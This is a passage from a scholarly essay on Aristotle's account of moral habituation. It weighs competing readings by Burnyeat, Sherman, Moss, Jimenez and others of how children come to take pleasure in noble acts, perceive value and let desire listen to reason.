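A review of Jimenez's book *Aristotle on Shame and Learning to Be Good* describes a more basic objection from John Cooper and Sarah Broadie, that nobody can take pleasure in virtuous acts before loving what is noble. Aristotle says in X.3 that one cannot have the just person's pleasure without being just, any more than the musician's pleasure without being musical. If that is right, the learner cannot become just through that pleasure.

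Jimenez defends Burnyeat by arguing that children have some tendency to be moved by the noble from the start. They love it enough to share in the pleasure, though not fully or reliably. The reviewer replies that Aristotle says nature only makes us able to receive the virtues and doesn't mention any initial tendency toward them, so we could equally well become vicious. However, it is hard to see how a child could be receptive to virtue if nothing noble could appeal to her. And if enjoying geometry makes people better at it, as Aristotle says in X.5, they must be able to enjoy it before they are good at it. So the X.3 remark is better evidence that the learner's pleasure is incomplete than that she has none.

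### Enjoying an act and enjoying its nobility

Even if the girl enjoys giving the boy his turn, she may not be enjoying its fairness. She might like her father's smile, the comfort of a familiar routine, or the noises the boy makes as he crashes the truck. Singpurwalla (2022), in a review of *Aristotle on Shame and Learning to Be Good*, notes that some scholars explain the learner's pleasure by rewards or familiarity. She points out that these explanations don't account for how anyone comes to enjoy the noble itself.

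The different pleasures would show up in different circumstances. If the girl enjoys her father's approval, she should lose interest when he leaves the room. If she enjoys the routine, she should be just as happy to hand over the truck when the boy has already had it all afternoon and it is her turn. Only a child who enjoys fairness would be pleased when turns are fair and annoyed when they aren't, even when the unfairness favours her. Few four-year-olds would pass the last test, though a child might pass it on some days before she passes it on most.

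She also needs some idea of fairness to enjoy an act as fair, which is one reason it matters that her father uses the word. He directs her attention to one of the many features of the act that she could enjoy. Harley's learner, who thinks of the noble as whatever people honour, would attend to a different feature, though she might do the same things.

Curzer would count the father's remarks as teaching and exclude them from habituation. But Burnyeat, like Cochran, defines teaching more narrowly. In his 1981 paper he says that teaching, in the sense that mainly interests Aristotle, is "explanatory illumination, the conveying of understanding". A father who says "that was fair" is not teaching in this sense, because he gives his daughter "the that" without "the why". In I.4, Aristotle also follows his remark about good habits with a verse praising the man who listens to good advice, which would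 be an odd choice if he thought good habits had to form without advice.

But the labels don't explain how she goes from taking pleasure in her father's smile to taking pleasure in the fairness of the act. Burnyeat describes the beginning and end of this change much better than the middle. In *The Learner's Motivation and the Structure of Habituation in Aristotle*, Hampson suggests that the learner need not begin with virtuous motives, because doing virtuous acts allows her to discover something that can change her motives. Hampson stresses the difference between acting oneself and observing others. A girl who gives up the truck to please her father can find out what it is like to be fair to someone, which she couldn't learn by watching her brother do it.

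This would make Burnyeat's account easier to believe, since the learner would not have to love the noble from the start. Whether she makes the discovery presumably depends on what she notices while acting, so the girl who watches only her father's face may share for years without learning anything about fairness.

Singpurwalla suspects that the gap is wider than Burnyeat and Jimenez allow. In IX.8, Aristotle says that someone who secures what is noble for himself gratifies the most authoritative part of himself, which she takes to be reason. If young learners take pleasure in being praised and the virtuous person's pleasure belongs to reason, they aren't enjoying the same thing. Singpurwalla proposes that learners first want people to approve of them, and want to deserve it. This leads them to think about what deserves approval, and as their reason develops they come to enjoy noble acts for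 their own sake. On this view, pleasure in the noble comes later than Burnyeat believes and requires some thinking from the learner.

### Whether there is a gap between the that and the why

Burnyeat's learner first knows which acts are noble and only later understands why. John McDowell follows Burnyeat's reading of Book II closely, as Schuringa (2022) notes in *Second Nature, Phronēsis, and Ethical Outlooks*, but he doubts there is a sharp break between these stages. Jimenez quotes McDowell's remark that what habituation produces is "already a perhaps primitive form of practical wisdom". She also quotes Iakovos Vasiliou, who says that practical wisdom results from acquiring certain habits. Neither McDowell nor Vasiliou thinks that the intellect develops only after habituation is complete.

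According to deVries, in a review of McDowell's *The Engaged Intellect*, McDowell thinks that a person gets the why by seeing how her separate judgements about what to do fit together as a coherent way to live. On this account, the why is not a justification from outside ethics, such as a proof that fair people satisfy more of their natural needs. McDowell compares this reflection to the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors rebuilding their ship at sea, who can replace any plank but must stand on the others while they do it.

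If that is the why, the girl can learn it without a new source of knowledge. She already knows that the boy should have a turn with the truck, that her brother should get half the cake, and that she shouldn't push in at the slide. When she notices that these have something in common, she begins to understand each one better. Schuringa accordingly describes moral education as a practice that gradually enables the learner to supply the why as well as the that.

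Burnyeat's own description of "the that" gives McDowell some support. If the girl has acquired a general attitude that no rules capture, she should be able to recognise fair acts in situations her father never mentioned. It is difficult to see how she could do so without any sense of what made the earlier acts fair. She need not put this into words, or think it through before she acts. In *Some issues in Aristotle's moral psychology*, McDowell (1998) argues that a person's reasons can explain what she did even when she did not deliberate beforehand, and that such reasons still reveal her character.

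However, McDowell has to depart from Aristotle at one point. Just as sailors rebuilding a ship may throw away planks, someone who reflects on how her judgements fit together may decide that some of them were wrong. As deVries explains, Aristotle doesn't seem to think that reflection could put the that at risk in this way, and McDowell proposes amending him. The amended view of moral education is more attractive, since it gives the boy who grew up among bullies a way to discover his mistake, but it is weaker evidence of what Aristotle thought.

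Jimenez objects to Vasiliou on different grounds. In the first chapter of the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle says that people with experience know "the that" but not "the why". Vasiliou uses this to explain I.4, and so treats experience of life and a good upbringing as one requirement. Jimenez replies that Aristotle names two requirements in I.3, where he says young people make poor students of ethics because they lack experience, "and further" because they follow their passions. Inexperience goes away with age, but the habit of following one's passions may not. She also points to III.8, where professional soldiers know a great deal about danger but lack the citizen soldiers' good habits. On her view, habituation teaches people what to aim at, and experience teaches them to recognise it in practice and bring it about. Aristotle illustrates the need for experience with the example that knowing light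 meat is healthy won't help anyone who doesn't know which meats are light.

Her argument is convincing, and it limits what habituation can do alone. Someone who loves generosity may not know how much money her friend needs or whether the offer would insult him. But Jimenez thinks that good habits supply part of what the learner knows, so she also disagrees with Terence Irwin, who holds that early training is non-cognitive and only stops our passions from distracting us when we listen to reason. Irwin's view is hard to reconcile with I.4, where Aristotle says that a good upbringing gives students starting points and does not just make them calm listeners.

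How sharp the gap is depends on how much an explanation must cover to count as the why. "He's been waiting" explains why the boy should have the truck, and a child can understand this within months of learning to take turns. Sherman, who sees habituation as critical practice from the outset, would expect at least this much. But most people learn late, or never, why fairness belongs in a good life. Burnyeat mainly has this larger explanation in mind when he says that the why comes after habituation, so he could accept that children learn many smaller reasons along the way.

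The comparison with the eclipse also allows someone to learn that an act is noble and why it is noble at the same time. Aristotle holds that we can't know why something is so before we know that it is so, but he doesn't require a delay between the two. A girl may learn at the same moment that it is the boy's turn and that he has been waiting, much as the observer on the moon sees both the eclipse and its cause. In other cases, such as keeping a promise to someone who has forgotten it, she may know for years that she should do it before she can say anything useful about why.

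## Habituation as the education of perception and emotion

A girl who has learned to take turns with a truck still has to work out what is fair when there are two biscuits and three children, or when a baby grabs the truck in the middle of her turn. Her father can't rehearse every case with her in advance. Sherman argues against the mechanical reading on the grounds that virtuous acts differ so much from one occasion to the next that a child cannot practise them without noticing the differences.

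In his 2007 book, Kristjánsson quotes Sherman's list of what such practice must include: "attending to a goal, recognizing mistakes and learning from them", understanding instructions, and following tips and cues. Suppose the girl holds out the truck just as the boy's mother is buttoning his coat, and her father says, "He's going home now." If she had learned only to hold out the truck after ten minutes, his remark would not help her. To learn from it, she needs some idea that she was trying to let the boy have a proper go, and she has to see that she left it too late. Next time she might check whether he is about to leave. For Sherman, habituation is a series of activities like this one, in which the child draws finer and finer distinctions.

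Some of Aristotle's general remarks about action support her. In II.2 he says that people have to consider for themselves what suits the occasion, as doctors and navigators do. In II.9 he says it is hard to define how far someone can stray from the mean before deserving blame, because the decision "rests in perception". According to Kristjánsson, Hursthouse reads Aristotle as denying that anyone could put a wise person's knowledge into rules that people without practical wisdom would fully understand. If Hursthouse is right, parents can't give a child a list of instructions to follow instead of looking for herself.

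Sherman still finds a use for simple rules. In her chapter for Carr and Steutel's collection *Virtue Ethics and Moral Education* (1999), she says that children typically begin with rules of thumb, such as that it is generous to give to people needier than oneself.

Sorabji (1980), in *Aristotle on the Role of Intellect in Virtue*, says that habituation involves "assessing the situation and seeing what is called for". He connects it with *nous*, which he describes here as intuitive perception. He thinks habituation also trains desire, because the learner comes to like doing what she sees she should do. As she meets more cases, she forms a more general idea of what they require, and she comes through habituation to like doing that too. For example, a girl might start by liking to give a particular boy his turn, and end up liking fairness.

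Sorabji's description fits a beginner less well. On the boy's first visit, the father is the one who sees that a turn is due. Vigani distinguishes recognising a virtuous act from working out what to do. When her father suggests letting the boy go first, the girl may recognise that this would be kind, long before she would have thought of it herself. So a child can begin to see what a situation requires while still depending on others for suggestions.

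Vigani also compares moral discernment with the trained perception of athletes. Expert cricket batters can tell roughly where a ball will bounce before it leaves the bowler's hand, because they have learned what to look for in his stride and release. Novices watch the same movements but can't use them. Baseball players at Duke University train this skill in virtual reality by calling each pitch a ball or a strike. After every correct call, the simulation cuts off the next pitch a little earlier, so they have to rely on earlier cues.

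This research is good evidence that repetition can train perception, and therefore that practising the same thing thousands of times need not be mindless. It doesn't show that the learner uses reasons, since a batter may be unable to say what he saw in the bowler's arm. A mechanical reader like Corcilius could accept nearly all of these findings.

### How someone can correct a fear

Virtue involves feeling rightly as well as acting rightly, so habituation has to change what the child feels. In her 1999 chapter, Sherman argues that Aristotle does not think of emotions such as fear and anger as simple sensations, like an itch, which parents could only try to make stronger or weaker.

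On Sherman's reading of Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, an emotion is about something and consists partly of an evaluation of it. Fear involves taking something to be dangerous, and anger involves taking oneself to have suffered an unfair injury. Bodily feelings can't distinguish one emotion from another, since a pounding heart may accompany many of them. Aristotle distinguishes contempt, spite and insolence by what each is about, not by how it feels. Sherman adds that if fear were only a feeling that thoughts of danger usually cause, a person could in principle feel it at the thought that cantaloupes are orange.

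Suppose a boy is afraid of his neighbour's dog, which runs up to him and barks. His father could give him sweets whenever the dog is near until he stops minding it. Or his father could kneel down, let the dog lick his hand, and show the boy how it bounces about when it wants to play. If the boy comes to see the barking as an invitation to play, he no longer takes the dog to be dangerous, and his fear should fade. He may also learn what a dangerous dog looks like, and become more afraid of one that stands stiffly and growls. The sweets could make him calm around both dogs, which would not be an improvement, because Aristotle thinks brave people still fear the right things to the right degree.

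Sherman can account for people who go on fearing things they believe are safe, because she says that the evaluation in an emotion can be less than a belief, such as a passing thought or a way of construing what is in front of us. The boy may sincerely say that the dog is friendly and still see it as a threat when it runs at him. Meeting the dog twenty more times will then probably help him more than another explanation. If habituation has to change how things look to someone, we should expect it to need repetition, though mechanical readers often treat that need as a point in their favour. This does not settle whether the change involves reason, since Aristotle thinks that animals also have the capacity by which things appear good or bad.

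Children begin to learn these evaluations before they can talk. Sherman cites Stanley Greenspan, who studied babies aged four to eight months and observed that their parents' expressions may help them tell their own feelings apart. Babies also learn from their parents' faces where danger is, and children whose parents show little expression tend to have more trouble recognising and controlling what they feel. A mother who looks alarmed when her baby crawls towards the stairs is already educating his fear, though she hasn't given him a reason he could understand.

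Reasons play a larger part in Sherman's example of Josh, a ten-year-old who is often furious about how his classmates treat him. A parent or teacher asks him to think about what made him angry in particular incidents and whether he was right to be. Sometimes the other children did taunt him, but at other times he was projecting his own hostility onto them. If Josh comes to see this, he will have less to be angry about.

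This is a convincing account of how thinking can change an emotion, and Sherman plausibly calls it a lesson in morality as well as psychology. But Josh is ten, and the mechanical reading is mainly about much younger children. Few three-year-olds could ask themselves whether their anger was justified.

Sherman also allows for less reflective methods. An angry person may see things more calmly if she relaxes her face and breathes slowly, and Sherman suggests that something like this may lie behind Aristotle's idea that we become good by doing good things. A learner who behaves as if she had a feeling may start to have the thoughts that go with it. On Sherman's view, though, the change in behaviour only prepares for a change in how the learner evaluates things.

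Hursthouse uses the example of racism to argue that adults train children's emotions and judgements together. Nobody is born despising a race, but a child with racist parents picks up their contempt, fear and amusement along with their ideas about which people are dangerous or ridiculous. The child doesn't first acquire neutral feelings and later learn whom to direct them at. The example also shows how badly this training can go, since the child becomes quick to notice supposed insults and threats, and every new feeling seems to her to confirm what her parents told her.

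Sherman likewise thinks that people have to change the evaluations in racist emotions, not just racist behaviour. She admits that a committed racist may refuse to examine his views, and that breaking down his attitude may then take "more resourceful methods" than argument. So even if an emotion includes a judgement, pointing out that the judgement is false may not change the emotion.

### Learning to say "please" and "thank you"

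Vigani thinks that a careful parent encourages a child to reflect even when teaching manners. She chooses this example because manners seem the least reflective of good habits. Parents start teaching children to say "please" and "thank you" when the children can barely speak, and the children soon say the words without thinking, so manners look like an easy case for the mechanical reader.

The parent begins by modelling the words, often before the child can say them. The child may sometimes copy the parent, and starts to pick up that these are things one says. Once the child can talk, the parent corrects her. If the child says "Juice!", the parent repeats the request with "please" at the end and has her say it again. Vigani doesn't count either step as instruction. The parent hasn't told the child that saying "please" is right, or why people say it, and an eighteen-month-old would have little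 interest in the explanation. Parents correct a child's grammar in the same way, without giving a grammar lesson.

When the child knows what her parent expects, prompts replace corrections. At first the parent asks, "What do you say?" Later she raises an eyebrow, clears her throat, or holds on to the juice and waits. Vigani says that these prompts aren't instruction either, because the child has to find the missing word herself. Eventually she says it without a prompt, and it becomes a habit. Vigani points out that Curzer describes a similar way of keeping learners on track without teaching them. One can stop them from acting wrongly, "allowing them to discover the right acts for themselves".

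The prompts also direct the child's attention. She wants to run off with the juice, and her parent's waiting brings her attention back to the person who gave it to her. A parent might later ask, "Did you see how pleased Grandma was when you thanked her?" The parent is pointing out something that makes the act worth doing, without labeling it as right. Vigani thinks feedback of this kind is where habituation and teaching start to overlap. She gives the example of a ski instructor who asks beginners on an icy slope whether it is better to stand on both feet or only the downhill one, and has them try both. He knows the answer, but they find it out for themselves, and it is hard to say whether he has taught them. Later discussions of gratitude and respect are clearly teaching, and they can take place while the child is still learning the habit.

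It is less clear that the early steps involve reflection. Behaviour therapists use much the same sequence of modelling, prompting and gradually fading the prompts, without having to assume that the learner reflects. A child who hears her father clear his throat may ask herself what she has forgotten, or the sound may simply prompt the words, as the sight of a lead brings a dog to the door. Vigani accepts that parents could produce the same behaviour by coercion or mindless conditioning, but she claims that this method *can* encourage reflection.

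The child's behavior in new situations would be better evidence. If she has only learned to say "thank you" when someone hands her something, she won't think to thank an aunt who helped her look for a lost toy but didn't find it. If she thanks her aunt without being prompted, she has probably noticed what the habit is for. Vigani quotes Sarah Buss, who says that in learning these phrases we learn that human beings "deserve to be treated with respect". That may be true of the child who thanks her aunt, but some children learn only the phrases.

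### What a learner finds out by acting

Vigani's child says "thank you" long before she feels grateful, so her early motives can't be those of a grateful person. Aristotle discusses a similar problem in II.4. He has said that people become just by doing just acts, and someone might object that anyone who does just acts must already be just. He replies that a person who doesn't know grammar can write something grammatical by luck or because someone tells her what to write. In the same way, a child can do something just before she is just.

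That leaves room for Hampson's suggestion, in *The Learner's Motivation and the Structure of Habituation in Aristotle*, that acting well can change the motives a learner starts with. Suppose a teacher sends a boy to sit with a classmate who is crying, and he goes to avoid getting into trouble. A girl watching from the door can see that the crying stops, but the boy finds out what it is like when someone is glad he came, and this may be part of why he goes the next time.

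The girl watching from the door can also see that the boy did some good, and she may be happy about it. Aristotle even says in IX.9 that we can observe our neighbours' actions better than our own. Hampson's contrast between acting and observing is therefore more plausible if the boy discovers something about himself rather than a further fact about the classmate. He learns that he can comfort someone and that he likes doing it. He could hardly learn this from the door, which would explain why Aristotle insists that people become good by acting and not by watching or listening.

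Hampson's chapter on *ethos* helps with a problem that Josh's age raised for Sherman. If Aristotle defines habituation by the learner's activity and leaves open which capacities it engages, it need not work the same way at every age. A toddler might mostly copy and notice, while a ten-year-old thinks about whether his anger is fair, and both could be acquiring a state of character by exercising it. On that definition, neither side can settle the dispute by appealing to the word "habituation".

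### Whether finer discernment is critical thought

Sherman calls habituation a "critical practice". Kristjánsson agrees that a child has to be active to learn anything significant, but he has his example of the unreflective craftsman in mind and thinks "critical" goes too far.

Kristjánsson also puts little weight on the reasons parents give. A mother who says, "Don't do that, you'll hurt your sister", has given a reason of sorts, but her son may never wonder why he shouldn't hurt his sister. Kristjánsson concludes that the boy is still only learning "the that". Ben Spiecker, another contributor to Carr and Steutel's collection, notes that parents often explain rules as if a young child could already see their point. So we can't tell how much a child understands from how much the parents explain.

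Much of this disagreement depends on what "critical" means. Everything on Sherman's list is a way of checking what one does against a goal. Kristjánsson's craftsman also does this when he planes a door because it sticks. He pays attention, corrects his work, and could tell a customer why he did it, though the reason is not a very deep one. If Sherman means only that learners check and correct what they do, the craftsman is an example in her favour.

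Sherman also wants to explain how children become adults with practical wisdom, and the example of the craftsman raises a difficulty for that explanation. He might plane doors expertly for forty years without thinking about what makes a house good to live in. Similarly, a child could become very good at spotting whose turn it is without ever asking why fairness matters. Sherman is right that this kind of practice gives a child abilities she will need for practical wisdom, but that doesn't show that it will lead her to ask the larger questions.

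Some advice in II.9 is probably the closest Aristotle comes to the kind of passage that Kristjánsson couldn't find. Aristotle tells people aiming at the mean to find out which errors they are prone to by noticing what gives them pleasure and pain. They should then drag themselves in the opposite direction, much as carpenters straighten warped wood. Someone who follows this advice examines her own character, decides what is wrong with it and chooses what to practise. This is habituation, and it is hard to see what more it would need to count as critical.

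But Aristotle is advising people old enough to attend his lectures. Since he thinks that reasoning develops later than desire, he presumably wouldn't expect a four-year-old to examine herself in this way. Randall Curren suggests that training in virtue could include practice in giving adequate reasons and respecting those that other people give, but this proposal has the same problem. Kristjánsson reports that Curren admits this is not straightforwardly Aristotle's view, because it rejects the idea that reason emerges later.

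Kristjánsson's own solution is that habituation teaches people to discern particulars, and verbal teaching later adds a general understanding of what is good for human beings. He leaves it to psychologists to explain how the two combine. Sherman could accept much of this, but she would have to give up the claim that habituation is critical from the beginning, at least if being critical includes asking why fairness matters. She could still say that a small child who checks whether the boy is about to go home is using her judgement, and that the child will need the same habit of looking when she is old enough to ask why he should have a turn at all.

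## Habituation as a change in how things appear

When the girl sees the boy's mother buttoning his coat and hands over the truck early, she has noticed something about the situation, but she may not have used a reason. Jessica Moss thinks habituation doesn't require one. On her reading of Aristotle, habituation is cognitive because it changes how things look to the learner, and non-rational because it works through capacities that people share with animals. She defends this reading in *Virtue Makes the Goal Right* (2011) and the book *Aristotle on the Apparent Good* (2012).

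### Appearance in *De Anima*

Moss's reading depends on *phantasia*, or appearance. Translators usually write "imagination", but Moss finds this inadequate in *Akrasia and Perceptual Illusion* (2009) because the Greek word comes from a verb meaning "to appear". In his treatise on the soul, *De Anima* (III.3), Aristotle describes *phantasia* as a movement that results from the activity of perception. It can present things that are no longer there, as in dreams, and it often presents things wrongly.

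An appearance is different from a belief. Aristotle's example is the sun, which looks a foot wide even to someone who is sure it is larger than the inhabited earth. He also thinks that animals have appearances but no beliefs. Moss concludes that *phantasia* is non-rational, since creatures without reason have it and in people it can conflict with reason.

In III.10 Aristotle uses the same capacity to explain action. Animals and people move because they want something, and what they want is either good or apparently good. Moss takes this to mean that appearances can present an object as good as well as identify it. Someone looking at a third slice of cake sees that it is cake, but it also looks good to her, and it may keep looking good while she believes she shouldn't eat it.

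Moss argues that when a creature without reason wants something as pleasant, it thereby wants it as good, without making a separate assessment. This makes it believable that a dog can see things as good even though it has no concept of goodness, but "good" then means very little more than "pleasant" in the dog's case.

Aristotle also thinks that feelings affect appearances. In *De Insomniis*, a short work on dreams, he says that a slight resemblance is enough to make a frightened coward see the enemy, or a lover see the beloved. People with a fever see animals in the lines on a wall. The stronger the feeling, the less resemblance it takes. Aristotle is explaining mistakes here and does not mention education. But if a coward's fear makes him see enemies who aren't there, training that changed what he fears should also change what he sees.

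### From pleasure to an end

Suppose the girl hands over the truck because her father tells her to, and finds that she enjoys it. For Moss, this enjoyment is already a way of perceiving something as good. The perception leaves memories, which after many visits affect how similar situations look to her. When a different child comes to play, giving him a turn looks good to her before she has done it, so she wants to do it. Once she is old enough to deliberate, she can work out how to bring about what looks good.

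Burnyeat and Moss both think that children learn through pleasure, but Moss also explains the lasting effect of that pleasure. In a definition that Bonasio quotes, Moss says that an appearance of goodness "derives from previous perception of its object as pleasant". This would explain why habituation needs repetition and why argument is a poor substitute for habituation, just as learning astronomy doesn't make the sun look bigger.

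But the account relies heavily on similarity, and any two visits are similar in many ways. The girl's memories might make sharing look good, or visitors, or that particular boy. Repeated pleasure doesn't seem to determine which of these she will come to find attractive. Bonasio raises a different worry, that pleasure is not the only apparent good. She argues that, at least in the *Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle's account of motivation also includes the good and the beautiful.

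Carron applies Moss's account to the emotions. He thinks that virtues of character are largely trained ways of feeling, and that an emotion is a pleasant or painful appearance of a situation that matters to someone. Practice changes how such situations appear to a learner, and so changes her emotions. Carron concludes that virtue of character is at least partly a skill of regulating emotion. This is more thorough than keeping one's temper, because a man who counts to ten before answering a rude waiter still sees an insult. A good-tempered man might instead see someone at the end of a double shift.

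Carron finds support in modern cognitive-behavioural therapy and in cognitive reappraisal, in which people deliberately reinterpret a situation that upsets them. Both are good evidence that people can change their emotions by changing how they see things. They are weaker evidence that the change is non-rational, since a patient in cognitive-behavioural therapy typically writes down her anxious thoughts and examines the reasons for them. Carron's view fits best with exposure, the part of the therapy in which someone afraid of lifts, for example, rides in one repeatedly until it stops looking dangerous.

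Readers who agree that habituation works on appearances can still disagree about what a false appearance does. Moss argues that, for Aristotle, nobody acts on an appearance while actively recognising that it is false. If a man swats at cracks in the wall because they look like insects, he can't have in mind that they are cracks. Moss thinks the same is true of the weak-willed person who eats the third slice. On her reading, the person's appetite has temporarily "covered over" their intellect, as Aristotle says feelings, illness and sleep can do, so they only mouth the words "I shouldn't".

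Cagnoli Fiecconi (2016), in *Ethics for Rational Animals*, thinks this is true of size but not of value. On her reading, Aristotle thinks nobody would try to fetch an object that looks small if they knew it was huge, but people do eat food that looks good even when they know it isn't good for them. When something appears good, a person can desire it despite knowing better. She infers that a virtuous person must be free of such false appearances, because contradicting them is not enough. This standard is demanding, but it fits Aristotle's contrast between the temperate person and the merely self-controlled one.

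### "Virtue makes the goal right"

Moss's claim about where people's ends come from has caused more controversy. In VI.12 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that virtue makes the goal right, and practical wisdom the things that lead to it. He says much the same in VI.13. In III.3 he says that we do not deliberate about ends. A doctor, for example, doesn't deliberate about whether to heal, only about how. Moss takes these remarks at face value. On this reading, virtue of character is a good state of the non-rational part, and habituation produces it by making the right things appear good. Reason then works out how to achieve them.

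A passage in III.5 gives her some support. Aristotle imagines an opponent who says that everyone pursues what appears good, that nobody controls the appearance, and that the end looks to each person as his character makes it look. Aristotle replies that if people are somehow responsible for their characters, they are also somehow responsible for how the end appears. He does not deny that character affects the appearance. He uses the word *phantasia* for this appearance, though he may only mean "how it looks" in the everyday sense.

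The rival view is that people need reason to discern which ends are good. Hämäläinen, in *Aristotle on the Cognition of Value*, defends this view and traces it to Aspasius, who wrote the earliest known commentary on the *Ethics* in the second century AD. Julius Walter and Eduard Zeller challenged it in the nineteenth century, but Hämäläinen knows of no recent interpreter who took their side before Moss. Rationalists, as he calls those who hold the older view, point out that Aristotle says in I.13 that reason urges people towards what is best, and in VI.13 that nobody is good in the strict sense without practical wisdom.

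Some rationalists also cite VI.9, where Aristotle seems to call practical wisdom a true conception of the end, but the Greek could equally mean a true conception of what leads to the end. Hämäläinen prefers the second translation because the first would contradict what Aristotle says about virtue and the goal three chapters later. He makes a large concession for a rationalist by concluding that something other than practical wisdom must supply the correct end.

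Another of his points is more troubling for Moss. The best human end, for Aristotle, is a whole life of acting well, and Hämäläinen observes that such an abstract end may not be immediately pleasant to pursue. It is hard to see how memories of happy afternoons with a truck could make a whole life appear good. As Hämäläinen describes her view, Moss holds that reason puts appearances into concepts so that people can use them in deliberation. She could therefore say that the girl starts with small ends, such as giving the boy his turn, and that reason later combines them into a general idea of living well. But reason would then do much to shape the adult's end, even if it didn't choose the smaller ends.

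A rationalist could also suggest that "virtue" in VI.12 means full virtue, which already includes practical wisdom. The line in Book VII that Sherman cited counts against this, since Aristotle says there that even natural virtue can teach the starting points of action. But he also compares them with the starting points of mathematics, which he says reason doesn't teach either. This comparison gives the rationalist some support, because people surely grasp the starting points of geometry with their intellects, even though nobody proves them. Aristotle may therefore be denying only that arguments supply our ends.

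Iakovos Vasiliou, who published a discussion of Moss's book in 2014, also thinks habituation does much to supply ends, but he doesn't treat what it produces as separate from practical wisdom. As Jimenez describes his account, good habits give the learner a grasp of virtuous acts as enjoyable in themselves, and without this grasp she couldn't properly understand an argument about ethics. This is difficult for Moss to accommodate. If arguments about ethics start from what the learner has grasped, she must have grasped it in a form that arguments can use. And if practical wisdom grows out of good habits, a non-rational capacity may never supply reason with a finished end.

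Moss's best reply is that where an end comes from is a separate question from whether an adult's capacities ever work apart. In VI.13 Aristotle says that Socrates was wrong to think the virtues were forms of practical wisdom, but right that they don't exist without it. So he can hold that character and practical wisdom always come together in a virtuous adult and still give them different jobs. A four-year-old also finds some things attractive and others horrible long before she can follow an argument about them. But Moss still has to explain how an appearance becomes a thought that can serve as a premise. Labelling the appearance doesn't seem to be enough, because the girl has to see what the appearances have in common before she knows what to label.

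### What experience adds

Jimenez accepts something like Moss's division of labour between virtue and practical wisdom, and takes no side on whether what habit teaches is rational. But she thinks Moss leaves out experience (*empeiria*). Jimenez says that by practical experience Moss mainly means pleasures and pains, so that it amounts to the same thing as habituation.

Experience in Aristotle's sense also comes from memory. In the *Posterior Analytics* he says that many memories of the same thing make up a single experience. But these memories need not be pleasant or painful. A girl might remember that visitors tend to leave soon after her mother clears away the cups. She can use this to judge when to offer the truck if she wants to be fair, but it doesn't make her want to be fair.

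Jimenez's contrast between professional and citizen soldiers shows that a person can have either one without the other. The professionals can recognise a false alarm, so they look braver than anyone else on the field, but they are the first to run when outnumbered. The citizen soldiers stay and die, though Jimenez adds that they often need orders from more experienced men to win.

In her view, the need for experience is why Aristotle says that the young can become mathematicians but not practically wise, and why he advises people to listen to the unproved opinions of the old, whose experience has given them "an eye". A child who gives her diabetic grandfather a box of chocolates may have good aims. Moss could accept most of this, since working out how to reach an end requires knowledge of the facts. But if, as Jimenez holds, people also need experience to recognise their ends in practice,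 good habits can make kindness appear good to the child without showing her what would be kind.

### A trained dog and a well-raised child

The dog that waits for its food used to lunge at the bowl, and a girl who has learned to wait for her turn used to grab. On Moss's account, both changed in the same basic way, and neither needed a reason. Pleasure and pain left memories that altered what looks good to them, so both now want to wait, which they used to resist.

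The most obvious difference is that the dog only waits, while the girl will eventually be able to take what looks good to her as an end and deliberate about how to achieve it, for example by asking how to share two biscuits fairly among three children. She will also be able to judge that something isn't good even though it looks good, which the dog can never do.

Cagnoli Fiecconi thinks the girl also perceives something the dog can't. On her reading, all animals can perceive things as pleasant. Only political animals, which for Aristotle include bees and ants as well as people, can perceive things as advantageous, because they have better memories than animals that live scattered. Only human beings can perceive things as fine or noble, because only human perception can undergo the right kind of training. Her model for this training is musical education. In *Politics* VIII, Aristotle says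 that melodies contain likenesses of character, and that someone who gets used to enjoying these likenesses is close to enjoying the real thing.

For Cagnoli Fiecconi, habituation involves more than attaching pleasure to the right objects. The girl learns to recognise a feature of actions, somewhat as a music student learns to hear that a tune is dignified. This would help with the problem about similarity, since a child who can perceive fairness can group the visits correctly without using reason. The account doesn't explain how she first picks out that feature, and the father's remarks probably have to help her do this.

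Those remarks also affect a child differently from a dog. Cagnoli Fiecconi thinks that the non-rational part has no concepts and can't grasp general explanations, even in humans. But people perceive a wider range of things than other animals do, and they can narrow their attention, so reason can influence what they notice. When the father says "Look how long he's been waiting", the girl may see the boy's impatience for the first time, while a dog would look at the father. Müller objects in *Aristotle on Virtue of Character and the Authority of Reason* that redirecting desire's attention falls short of commanding desire.

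How much a two-year-old differs from the dog depends on which of these accounts is right. If Moss's mechanism is all that is involved, the two learn alike, and the differences come later. If Cagnoli Fiecconi is right, the child may already be learning to perceive something that the dog can't. Aristotle seems to favour the second view in *Politics* I.2, where he says that only human beings perceive good and bad, and just and unjust. He says this, however, while explaining why nature gave speech to human beings and only voice to other animals, and his word for speech, *logos*, also means reason.

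## What it means for desire to listen to reason

Vigani doubts that habituation is wholly non-rational, partly because desire can listen to reason. Her argument rests on a few lines near the end of I.13, and scholars disagree about what kind of listening those lines describe.

### Obeying, agreeing and being persuaded

Desire conflicts with reason in both weak-willed and self-controlled people, but in the temperate or brave person it speaks with the same voice as reason (*homophōnei*). Desire may agree with reason because it follows reason, or because both have learned to favor the same things. Aristotle's verb fits either explanation, and much of the dispute is about which one he means.

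Aristotle uses a Greek idiom to explain how a part of the soul without reason can share in it. *Logon echein*, literally "to have *logos*", can mean having an account of something, as a mathematician has a proof. With a person as its object, it can mean heeding them. W. D. Ross's translation of the *Nicomachean Ethics* imitates the pun by contrasting "taking account" of one's father or friends with "accounting for" a mathematical property. Accounting for the angles of a triangle requires being able to say why they add up to two right angles, but someone can take account of her father by doing what he tells her without knowing why.

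The comparison therefore suggests that desire doesn't grasp reason's grounds, but it leaves open why desire complies. A father can give orders, but a friend usually can't, and we take account of our friends because we trust them or care what they think.

Aristotle adds that admonition, reproach and encouragement show that desire is in some way "persuaded" by reason. "Persuaded" is Ross's translation, while the older one in *Division of the faculties and resulting division of the virtues* has only "amenable to reason". The Greek verb, *peithesthai*, covers both being persuaded and obeying, so we can't tell from the word alone whether desire is convinced or just complies.

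This evidence is also less direct than it looks, because the practice of admonishing people shows that speech can change what they want, but not that desire can take in speech without help from the hearer's own reason. Suppose a man tells his friend that she'll feel awful tomorrow if she opens another bottle, and she stops wanting it. She may have worked out that he was right and only then lost her taste for the wine. This matters for small children, whose reason could give very little help.

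Aggio (2015), in *Razão e desejo*, points out that a desire which reason can persuade seems to do some reasoning itself, though we shouldn't confuse desire with reason. Jennifer Whiting brings the two closest together. According to the book that grew out of Cagnoli Fiecconi's thesis, Whiting thinks a virtuous person's soul has a single practical part, which divides into rational and non-rational aspects only in people whose desires conflict with their reason. Cagnoli Fiecconi replies that Aristotle says only that the rational part is double *if* we should say the desiring part has reason, and that he may not accept this condition.

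### Directing desire's attention

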